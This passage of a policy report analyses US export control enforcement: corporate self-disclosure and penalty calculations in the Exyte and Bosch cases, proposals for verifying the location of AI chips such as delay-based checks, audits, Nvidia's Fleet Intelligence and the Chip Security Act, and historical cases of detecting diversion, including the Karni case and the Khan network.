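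Trained employees can catch what software cannot, because those who take orders or visit sites often know more about the customer than the compliance office does. Ford, a trade consultant writing for an exporters' association, recommends training engineers and staff in purchasing, sales, finance and customer service as well as compliance officers. Compliance officers also need the training. The Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes Bosch's compliance officers as "ill-equipped" to advise on the foreign direct product rule. Other companies had raised the possibility that the rule applied, and Bosch missed several of these chances to correct its mistake.

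Records matter mostly after something has gone wrong. A company that claims its foreign product contains too little American content to fall under the EAR must be able to show the calculation. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) lists such calculations and record-keeping among the technical matters BIS policed in its early 2026 settlements.

An audit catches mistakes that the daily procedures repeat, such as a misclassified product. If 5% of shipments are bad, an auditor who checks 50 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a thousand is bad, the chance is about 5%. Random audits are therefore much more likely to find a misread rule, which affects many shipments, than an employee who diverts one order a year.

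Finally, employees need a way to report a problem without going through the manager whose sale is at stake. With such a channel, local staff at Cadence might have told the compliance officer what they knew about the customer. Once a problem is reported, a firm must decide whether to tell the government.

### Exyte reports itself

BIS generally gives credit for a voluntary self-disclosure only if it arrives before the government learns of the matter from another source. Disclosing a minor violation carries little risk. Under the policy Axelrod announced in 2022, BIS said it would answer most disclosures of technical violations with a no-action or warning letter within 60 days, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In serious cases, disclosure halves the starting point for the fine under the penalty guidance that BIS revised in September 2024.

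The case of Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories, shows how self-disclosure can benefit a firm. Its Chinese subsidiary was helping to build a plant for SMIC's Beijing company. Between March 2021 and March 2022, the subsidiary arranged for suppliers in China to provide 884 items, including flowmeters, pressure transmitters and devices that protect equipment from drops in voltage. All were classified as EAR99. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, the subsidiary knew who the buyer was but "did not appreciate" that a sale by a Chinese distributor to a Chinese customer could need an American licence. Exyte discovered the transfers, investigated and reported them. BIS charged it with 13 violations involving goods worth $2,850,030 and settled in January 2026 for $1.5 million.

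Screening software could have found SMIC Beijing on the Entity List, but only if someone had thought to screen a domestic Chinese sale. Exyte's procedures did not properly cover such sales, so the failure was in training and written guidance.

The maximum penalty appears to be about $8.4 million, the sum of the limits for the 13 transfers. BIS's charging letter applies the statutory limit to each violation separately, and ten of the transfers were small enough for the fixed sum of $374,474 to apply, including a transfer of two flowmeters worth $993. The law firm Arnold & Porter, writing on Mondaq, gives a lower maximum of about $5.7 million, which is twice the total value of the goods.

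The guidance sets the starting point for a penalty according to whether the firm disclosed the violation and whether BIS considers the case "egregious", a judgement based mainly on wilfulness, awareness and harm. BIS then adjusts the figure for other factors. Applied to Exyte, the highest possible starting points are:

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Firm disclosed | Half the transaction value: $1.43 million | Half the statutory maximum: $4.2 million |
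| Firm did not disclose | The transaction value: $2.85 million | The statutory maximum: $8.4 million |

BIS did not state in the order which column it used. The $1.5 million penalty is just above the limit for a disclosed, non-egregious case, so that column seems more likely.

Suppose Exyte had known in advance that disclosure would cost it $1.5 million. If it expected BIS to treat the case as ordinary, it risked a $2.85 million penalty by staying silent, and silence was cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery was above 53%. If it feared that BIS would call the case egregious, it risked $8.4 million, and disclosure was cheaper on average if that chance was above 18%. The higher figure is more plausible because BIS treats deliberate concealment as an aggravating factor. A firm's guess about how BIS will classify its conduct can therefore matter as much as the discount.

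Disclosure had other benefits for Exyte. BIS did not impose a denial order, and it agreed not to bring further administrative proceedings over the transactions Exyte had reported, provided Exyte kept to the settlement. A firm that stays silent has to worry that a former employee or a distributor will report it for as long as the government can still bring a case.

Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, draws a less encouraging lesson. Exyte reported itself, the goods were EAR99, and distributors had made the transfers, yet the company paid more than half the value of the goods. A firm in a similar position might reasonably wonder whether to report at all. This is a real drawback of strict treatment, because without Exyte's report BIS might never have learned that one Chinese company had sold flowmeters to another.

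### Reporting to prosecutors

A firm that suspects a wilful violation also has to decide whether to approach the Justice Department, which adopted a single policy on corporate self-disclosure in March 2026. Under the policy, prosecutors will decline to bring charges if the company reports the misconduct voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, provided there are no aggravating circumstances, such as especially serious or widespread misconduct or a previous offence.

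The department's National Security Division was previously stricter. It usually offered a company that met its conditions a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors do not bring charges as long as the company keeps to agreed terms. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* notes that such agreements remain available when aggravating circumstances rule out a full declination. The company would then receive a fine at least 50% below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines.

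Companies cannot easily predict whether prosecutors will find aggravating circumstances, because almost any export offence touches national security. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, found only four public resolutions in the decade that the division ran its own policy. Two were declinations for organisations that were closer to being victims of their own employees' fraud. The other two were more typical commercial cases. The software company SAP received a non-prosecution agreement, as did Unicat, a seller of chemical catalysts, whose new owner received a declination. The three lawyers argued that companies might not come forward until they had seen prosecutors decline ordinary commercial cases, which prosecutors could not do until companies came forward.

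Two months later, Bosch avoided a criminal case by disclosing its violations. It was not a victim, since it had earned about $11.4 million from the sales to Huawei, and its violations had lasted four years, but prosecutors found no aggravating circumstances. The Justice Department also let Bosch count part of the profit it gave up towards its $36.2 million BIS penalty. The penalty alone was more than three times the profit, so the violations were not worthwhile even with disclosure.

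A smaller or more culpable company can't infer from one declination what to expect. A declination also protects the company but not its employees, and the policy requires a cooperating company to identify the people involved, who may include the manager who has to approve the disclosure.

### Less help, more enforcement

If violations often come from confusion, a government that raises fines should also answer more of firms' questions. BIS seems instead to have engaged less with industry while emphasising enforcement. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), a November commentary presenting the views of experts at CSIS and the University of Georgia, describes this pattern and proposes four steps to keep the burden of compliance manageable.

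In September 2025 BIS began restricting the public sessions of its technical advisory committees, where companies comment on new rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* reports that BIS has been engaging less with the public on export controls and processing licence applications more slowly, partly because of staff turnover and the government shutdown. Slow licensing makes compliance more expensive, because companies can lose orders while they wait, and it gives them more reason to look for an interpretation of the rules under which they need no licence.

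Outreach continues. The U.S. Commercial Service's *Export Compliance Essentials* (2026) advertised a webinar series for April and May 2026, beginning with an introduction to BIS and the basics of exporting. BIS's budget request would also pay for engineers and other specialists to help review licences. But the request for enforcement is much larger, an increase from $122 million to $301 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

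Small firms lose the most when free advice disappears. Suppose a compliance officer and screening software cost $200,000 a year. That is 10% of sales for a company that exports $2 million a year and 0.01% for one that exports $2 billion. The large company will need more than one officer, but compliance will still take a far smaller share of its sales, and it can pay a law firm to answer the questions that BIS no longer answers. BIS does consider a firm's size and ability to pay when it sets a penalty, and it suspended Coastal's. But that relief comes only after a violation, and Coastal's brushes had already reached Beijing.

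### Paper programmes and late reports

One objection is that a compliance programme can exist mainly for show. If BIS reduces penalties for firms that have one, a firm can buy a manual and an online course as insurance while its sales staff carry on as before. Carlson and Huneke (2024), in *It May Not Be Worth the Paper (or Pixel) It's Written On*, argue that several common ways of strengthening export compliance rest on outdated assumptions and don't work.

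BIS judges whether a programme was adequate and gives weight to whether it uncovered the problem. That is sensible, but BIS usually makes the assessment after a violation, when the programme has already failed at least once. Regular inspection would be a better test. In Britain, government inspectors audit companies that hold open licences, which cover many shipments under one permission. An inspector can ask how many orders the compliance staff stopped last year and who tried to overrule them, which a company cannot answer well if its compliance manual was written only for show.

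Leniency may also encourage firms to wait. A company that finds a violation could prepare a disclosure and file it only when discovery looks likely. This is risky because, to earn leniency, the company must report before the government finds out, and it may not know that an investigation has begun. The Justice Department also expects prompt disclosure. But Bosch remained eligible for a declination after missing several outside warnings, which gives slow firms some reassurance. If prosecutors measure promptness from when a firm recognises a violation, rather than from when it should have recognised it, the firm has more time to profit from misreading the rules.

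Neither inspection nor prompt reporting solves the problem of sales that the firm cannot trace. A company that sells through a distributor often depends on the distributor to name the final customer, so it can screen every name it receives and still not know where the goods went. Fisher-Owens told Kharon that exporters used to be able to insist on final customers' full Chinese names, but that this has become harder since Beijing instructed Chinese businesses to ignore some American sanctions.

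## The case for verifying where controlled goods go

Some researchers and legislators want sellers and governments to keep checking where controlled goods are after delivery, because exporters often lose track of them after the first sale. Regular checks would make diversion harder to carry out and quicker to notice.

Supporters of verification mainly object that prosecution comes too late. Investigators often learn of a shipment only after the forbidden buyer has the goods, and even a record fine doesn't bring them back. The delay is especially harmful with AI chips because a buyer can use them at once and may get most of their useful life before a verdict. Suppose a broker ships 500 chips a month to China. The buyer will have 12,000 chips if investigators take two years to notice, but only 500 if a failed check alerts them after a month. The failed check also gives the broker's suppliers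 a reason to refuse the next order.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about a tenth of the computing capacity for training AI that China acquired that year. These figures come from a model that extrapolates from known cases. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. Nvidia maintains that the authorities and the press have found only negligible diversion, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

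Such wide disagreement is possible because nobody tracks the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that chip controls rely on officials being able to detect diversion through third countries after a sale, but give them no way to do it. Better detection would therefore also make large fines a stronger deterrent.

### From the chip designer to the user

Some customers buy AI chips directly from Nvidia, which designs them. Others buy finished machines from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro, or go through distributors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that distributors usually sell to resellers, many of them small firms around the world, rather than directly to users. A chip can therefore pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user.

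Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's diversion only if they have knowledge of it, and the reseller may be the only company that sees a red flag. If a trading firm with no data centre orders 200 servers, the reseller has good reason to be suspicious, while Nvidia may see only a routine order from a large server builder.

The companies that are easiest to punish often know the least about the final sale. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign reseller without its government's consent, but American officials may need that government's help to read the reseller's records, and the Justice Department needs an extradition to put the owner on trial.

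Shortening the chain doesn't always help. CNAS's model includes smugglers who set up a real cloud company in a third country, buy large numbers of chips directly from server builders or chip makers, and re-export some of them. The seller is then dealing with a customer that has a data centre and a plausible use for the chips.

Location checks could make sellers more accountable. If Nvidia learned that a customer's chips had stopped responding or had turned up in China, that would be a red flag the next time the customer placed an order. CNAS adds that the data could identify which exporters and later owners had handled each smuggled chip.

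### Ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten mechanisms that they think could be in place within about a year. They rate each on how reliably it would catch state-backed buyers, companies that buy through shells, and firms set up to broker illegal sales. A high rating means all three would find the mechanism difficult to evade. Medium means a sophisticated violator could evade it, and low means one with moderate resources could do so alone. The ratings are the researchers' judgement and are not based on tests. Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that has promoted location checks.

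| Mechanism | Who carries it out | Main costs | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Exporter, accredited auditor or BIS | Staff time, which software could reduce | Low |
| On-site inspection | BIS or accredited auditor | Travel and labour; the costliest to repeat | High |
| Video inspection with fixed cameras | BIS or accredited auditor | Secure cameras and their installation | Medium |
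| Video walkthrough | BIS or accredited auditor, with the owner's staff | Staff time on both sides | Medium |
| Random return requests | BIS or accredited auditor; the owner ships the chips | A chip registry, secure storage and trained embassy staff | High |
| Delay-based location check | Chip maker sets it up; exporter or owner runs it | Under $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | High |
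| Stronger customer checks | Exporter, accredited auditor or screening platform | Research time and software | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Accredited auditor, with review by BIS | Audits and a reporting system | Medium |
| Comparison of stated use with line of business | Accredited auditor | Local research | Low |
| Cloud audits | Cloud provider reports to BIS or an auditor | Collecting and reviewing usage records | Medium |

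In document tracing, a checker takes a random sample of chips and compares the licence, invoice and purchase order with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. The method suits direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries. It is much weaker further down the chain, where a reseller can withhold or forge its records.

An inspector who visits a data centre can read the serial numbers on a sample of machines, but needs to know which chips should be there. BIS's export records show what a company has received over time, but not what it holds today. Most owners have no duty to keep an inventory for BIS, although data centres in its validated end-user programme must keep one and report twice a year. An inspector should also check that the machines work, since prosecutors allege that smugglers in the Super Micro case used dummy servers to stage an inspection.

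Video inspections are cheaper but easier to cheat, because computer-generated footage could replace the real feed. Fixed cameras can carry a digital certificate that shows which device recorded the footage, and each camera can be placed in view of another. During a video walkthrough, the auditor might ask the employee holding the camera, without warning, to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

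Inspections of declared sites can also miss undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it relied on routine inspections of particular facilities. Similarly, an auditor could find all 1,000 chips that a company declared and still miss another 500 that it left off the list.

BIS could also ask owners to send in randomly chosen chips for inspection. Under this proposal, it would pick serial numbers from a central registry and give the owners a short deadline, perhaps 24 to 48 hours, to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. If a company has diverted one chip in ten, 30 random requests have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip, but the chance falls to 26% if it has diverted one in a hundred.

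The requests should cause little disruption, because data centres already remove faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. The high rating may be generous, though. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler who knew where every chip was and could get it back from the user might meet a 48-hour deadline. That would be much harder once the chips had been resold to many buyers.

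Stronger customer checks take place before the sale. In high-risk cases, the exporter would collect the names of the buyer's owners, directors and large shareholders, and the address of its data centre. Software would then search company filings for links to organisations on the government's lists. This search could expose a hidden parent company if the database was complete, but it could not show what the buyer did with the chips later. Comparing the buyer's stated use with its line of business is an even cruder check, because a smuggler can buy a company that would plausibly need the chips.

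Cloud audits cover users who rent chips rather than own them. A provider would calculate each customer's computing use by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed used and the time. For example, a customer who rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days and runs them at 40% of their peak speed performs about 10²⁴ operations. The auditor would compare this figure with the provider's bills. Providers would need to share information, because a customer could stay below a limit by spreading its work across several of them. The same records could show whether a data centre was supplying a Chinese company with more computing power than the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule.

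### What a delay check can prove

A delay check uses a chip's response time to calculate the farthest away it could be. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which identifies the chip, and the server measures the round-trip time.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds, a signal can cover at most 200*t* km, so the chip can be no more than 100*t* km from the server. A 10-millisecond round trip puts it within about 1,000 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay.

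Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. That rules out China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. It doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since parts of Indonesia are also within 1,000 km, but tests from several servers would narrow down the area. The test has to be stricter near a border, so a server 150 km from China would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds.

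A slow reply proves little about a chip's location, because the cause could be distance, a busy network or an indirect route. The owner can easily add delay but has only limited ways to reduce it. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use private fibre and fast connections to make a chip seem closer than it is. Some specialised links, such as radio, carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. Even at that speed, a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away, which rules out Hainan.

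Location checks based on response time assume that the reply comes from the right chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A computer in Malaysia could then respond on behalf of a chip in China, and the timing would wrongly place the chip in Malaysia. They propose identifying chips by a hardware fingerprint instead, a method that re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. An attacker could also take control of a landmark server and falsify its measurements.

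These attacks take skill and money. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that checks based on software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but defends them as a cheap deterrent that could be ready much sooner. That seems right for smugglers who hide servers in shipments labelled as tea or toys, a practice Chinese chip sellers have described to reporters. The high rating might not hold against a government that wanted the chips badly enough.

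Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) expects location checks to be accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbour. The checks also do not show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia will pass even if a Chinese company is renting it over a network.

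Location verification would cost little compared with the trade at stake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate much higher server costs, but even their highest annual figure is about a tenth of the $120 million value of one reported order for smuggled servers.

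Few other controlled goods could be checked this way. A vacuum pump has no secret key and usually no network connection, so its seller would still have to rely on documents and visits.

### Private auditors

BIS does not have enough staff to inspect every large data centre that holds American chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want it to accredit private auditors, who could direct video walkthroughs, inspect sites and review customer checks. No such system exists yet. BIS could make an audit a condition of an export licence, which would give a foreign buyer a reason to let the auditor in.

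The auditors would file reports in a standard format on an online platform run by BIS. The platform would compare them with export licences and shipment records and flag any customer that had bought more than a set number of chips without a report. Without this check, an exporter might avoid scrutiny by leaving a customer out. BIS officers would review the high-risk cases and decide what to do next.

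The reliability of the audits would depend heavily on who chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with private auditors who measured factories' pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported levels just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements, the reports became much more accurate and the factories polluted less. An export auditor whose next contract depended on a chip reseller would face the same temptation to overlook missing servers. BIS could reduce that temptation by assigning the auditors itself and rechecking some of their work.

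### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress may soon require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. The Act is one of three bills that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach to the annual defence bill. It is not yet law because Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century, according to Eastland.

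The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose delay checks or settle for periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also included the option of having American companies certify that they still had continuous control of their chips. The law could therefore result in anything from near-constant monitoring to little more than an annual visit.

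Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or come at short notice. An owner who knows the date in advance has time to move or replace equipment. The Commerce Department could fix this in its rules. The Act would also require chip makers to share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

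The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They never put this in writing, according to Foster's account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

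On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after shipment.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends data on power use, temperature and faults to Nvidia. Nvidia says the program cannot change the server's settings. Once a day, the service also checks signed measurements from each chip to confirm that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The software can indicate which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking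 for AI chips*. Avellar and Grunewald explain that it estimates location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

The signed checks work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. They leave out the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100s prominent in CNAS's account of smuggling in 2024. The 100,000 chips covered are also fewer than a quarter of those smuggled over two years, according to an estimate Tavenner cites. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin, which models it will cover or what will happen to a company that refuses.

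A smuggler is unlikely to install the software on a diverted server, so it will expose diversion only if somebody has a list of the chips that should be reporting and asks about those that are not. The registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose could provide the list, but covering later resales abroad would require help from resellers and foreign governments.

### Security, privacy and lost sales

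R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that the Chip Security Act would create an "attack surface", meaning more points where a hacker could break in. Nvidia has also said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. Supporters reply that the bill requires none of these. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause stating that the bill doesn't require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation.

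The clause addresses the fear that Washington could switch off a customer's chips, but any program that exchanges messages with an outside server can contain a flaw. A hacker could do less with a program that only signs replies than with one that controls the chip. Nvidia has also published its monitoring program's code so that customers can inspect it.

The drawback of leaving out a kill switch is that a chip that turns up in China will keep working. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. That would make diverted chips less useful, but it would also give foreign customers much more reason to worry about remote shutdown.

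The strength of the privacy objection depends on how much data the system collects. A delay check reveals roughly where a chip is, whereas Fleet Intelligence also records how heavily a customer uses the chip, which a competitor might like to know. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are, and that data centres with no outside connection could choose audits instead. Nvidia has not said whether it will share location data with BIS outside an audit, and a foreign customer could reasonably hesitate until it does.

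Sellers may care more about the time spent on compliance than about the cost of the servers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new American rules on remote access already meant extra checks for honest Malaysian customers. He feared this would slow sales, but said his company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. BIS could formally offer to process applications faster for buyers who agree to location checks.

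Delay checks also leave a gap during shipping, because a chip cannot respond to a message until it is installed, and a smuggler can divert it before then. Carrier records and a deadline for the first check would help. If each chip had to respond within 60 days of delivery, a broker could still divert one large order, but would find it harder to place another under the same company's name.

Even then, a chip could miss a reply for reasons other than diversion. At the replacement rate found in the supercomputing study, about 450 of the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers would need replacing in an ordinary year, and owners would switch off others for maintenance or to save power. Somebody would have to find out which of the chips that failed to reply had been diverted to China.

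## How likely is an illegal export to be detected?

Most controlled goods can't be checked remotely over a network, so investigators learn about diversion mainly from people and paperwork. Fines deter little if diversion is rarely detected, but nobody has measured how often it is. Known cases are a poor guide to the detection rate because some kinds of violation are much easier to find than others.

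### Where the leads come from

An anonymous tip led to one of the best-documented cases. In 2003 Asher Karni, an Israeli electronics dealer in Cape Town, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps from an American manufacturer through a broker in New Jersey. Triggered spark gaps are fast electrical switches that hospitals use in machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also detonate a nuclear weapon. The paperwork listed a hospital in Soweto as the recipient, although a hospital would normally need only a handful. A tipster in South Africa told American officials that the switches were going to Pakistan. Agents had the manufacturer disable the first 66, let the shipment leave, and followed it through Cape Town to Islamabad. They arrested Karni when he flew to Colorado for a holiday, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

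Employees can tell investigators what a company says in private. Ashley Yablon, a lawyer at the American subsidiary of the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, told the FBI in 2012 about plans to conceal sales of American equipment to Iran. Reuters had already published evidence of the sales, so investigators could compare the two accounts. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017.

Companies notice when a rival wins orders that they have turned down. Seagate had announced its sales to Huawei, so its two rivals almost certainly knew about them. Axelrod urged companies in that position to use BIS's confidential reporting form, since the agency "can't act on information we don't have". A competitor is less likely to hear about a secret sale, though, and may have a commercial reason to exaggerate what it does hear.

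Self-reports can reveal violations that outsiders would probably never find. Microsoft told the authorities that its Russian subsidiary had sold software licences to companies on the Entity List, including one that builds warships for the Russian navy. It paid BIS and OFAC a combined $3.3 million. But self-reports reveal little about deliberate smuggling, because they come only from companies that look for their own mistakes and decide to admit them.

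Customs officers work from the shipment details that exporters file electronically. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all see these filings. Officers can hold a parcel if the value, the buyer or the route looks wrong, but doing so can also warn a smuggler. After officers detained a package at a New York airport, Nikolay Goltsev, who was sending electronics to Russia through companies in Brooklyn, wrote to a partner that they would need to ship from several companies to avoid attention.

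Shipping records can also reveal diversion after delivery. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove diversion, because the other chips may be in storage or awaiting installation.

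Banks see payments that never appear on a customs form, such as a Moscow company paying for goods that are supposedly staying in Turkey. In June 2022, BIS and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) asked banks to watch for customers evading export controls on Russia. Over the next year or so, financial institutions filed 333 reports covering nearly $1 billion in suspicious transactions. In an earlier case, Reuters reported that HSBC's internal investigation of Huawei's business in Iran helped prosecutors bring charges against Huawei and its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou.

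An end-use check is a visit by officials to confirm who has an item and what they are doing with it. It can fail if the owner is prepared. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and prosecutors say one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. BIS still became suspicious enough to hold shipments to the buyer, long before the indictment became public.

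Officials also need the host government's permission to visit. In October 2022, after long delays in China, BIS announced that it would begin restricting a company's purchases if the host government prevented a check for 60 days. If the obstruction continued for another 60 days, BIS could add the company to the Entity List.

Undercover agents can pose as sellers. American customs investigators set up a sham company in Philadelphia and spent years corresponding with Amir Ardebili, who bought military parts for Iran. They met him in Tbilisi, Georgia, in 2007, had him arrested, and took a laptop containing leads to other suppliers. He pleaded guilty and received five years in prison. This method works best against buyers who need a new supplier, because those who already have one they trust have no reason to answer an agent's email.

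### From shopping list to front company

Most of these routes start with a suspicious transaction, but counterintelligence (uncovering and disrupting a foreign government's secret operations) often starts with what that government is trying to build.

Analysts begin by working out what the programme needs but can't make. A plant that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges needs strong metal for the rotors, special magnets and bearings, vacuum equipment, and frequency converters to control the motors. If a country can make its own rotors but not its own bearings, its buyers will probably look for bearings abroad. Intercepted messages, defectors, parts recovered from weapons and enquiries that suppliers have refused can help complete the list. If a broker approaches five manufacturers and each has a 20% chance of reporting the enquiry, the chance that at least one does so is 67%.

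Agents then warn the companies most likely to receive an order. This is practical when only a few companies make the item, as with hard disks, and much harder with a common electronic component. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for particular sales. A warning may reveal what the government knows, so agents sometimes describe the goods without naming the suspected buyer.

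The next step is to look for front companies. A new trading firm might share a telephone number, director or freight forwarder with one the government has already listed. One agency may hold the shipping record and another the bank report. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Commerce and Justice departments launched in 2023, tried to bring such information together. According to Axelrod, it combined experts from BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations with prosecutors in 14 locations, supported by analysts in Washington.

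Once agents identify a front company, they must choose between making arrests and continuing to watch. Suppose a broker ships 100 parts a month, and six months of surveillance would lead agents to four others who each ship the same amount. Waiting lets another 600 parts through, but arresting all five brokers then stops 400 more parts a month than arresting the first one alone. Six weeks after the arrests, those extra stopped shipments would equal the 600 parts let through, provided nobody takes over the trade. The calculation is different if one of those 600 parts is the last thing a weapons programme needs. Agents can sometimes avoid the choice by disabling the goods, as they did in the Karni case.

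### The Khan network and the BBC China

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of engineers and traders in several countries. Early's *Busted Sanctions* describes Dubai as the network's central hub. The city was a good place to hide such a business because it had more than 8,000 Iranian-owned companies, and over 200 ships left for Iran every day.

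Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant with about 10,000 centrifuges. A company in Malaysia made many of the parts and shipped them to Dubai. It later said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on strategic exports at the time, so officials had no licence application to question. Ordinary export enforcement would have had little chance of finding the factory.

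Intelligence services found Khan's network by watching him. According to the Butler Review of 2004, a British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, analysts had linked Khan by the spring of 2000 to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By the summer of 2002 they knew that he was running the network through associates in Dubai and had production facilities in Malaysia. The CIA also had a source inside the network, Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who helped supervise the Malaysian production and later said he had given the agency information about the shipments.

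Authorities can miss part of an illegal shipment even when they have an informant, the name of the ship and the help of two allied governments. In early October 2003 the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, and American and British intelligence knew what was aboard. The German government asked the owner to divert the ship, and the captain took it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers. They missed another container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya the following March, and Libya itself reported its arrival.

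In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The seizure probably strengthened the case for doing so, but Libya had approached the British about a deal that March, so it can't have been the only cause. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and received a pardon the next day.

The operation supports the argument for waiting, since an early arrest in Dubai might have left the factory and most of the traders in business. But while the services were watching, the network sold Libya the design for a nuclear warhead. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to act against Khan in 1975 and again in 1986 because it wanted to follow him. If Lubbers was right, the choice to keep watching Khan allowed him to start the trade that the BBC China operation later helped to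 end.

### Secret evidence in open court

An intelligence service can act on an informant's report, but a prosecutor usually needs evidence that the defence can challenge. In the United States, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets out how courts handle classified information in criminal cases. Before trial, the government can ask the judge to let it give the defence a summary in place of a secret document. A defendant who wants to reveal classified information at trial must give notice. The judge then holds a closed hearing to decide what is relevant and whether a summary, or an admission of certain facts, would give the defendant substantially the same ability to make a defence.

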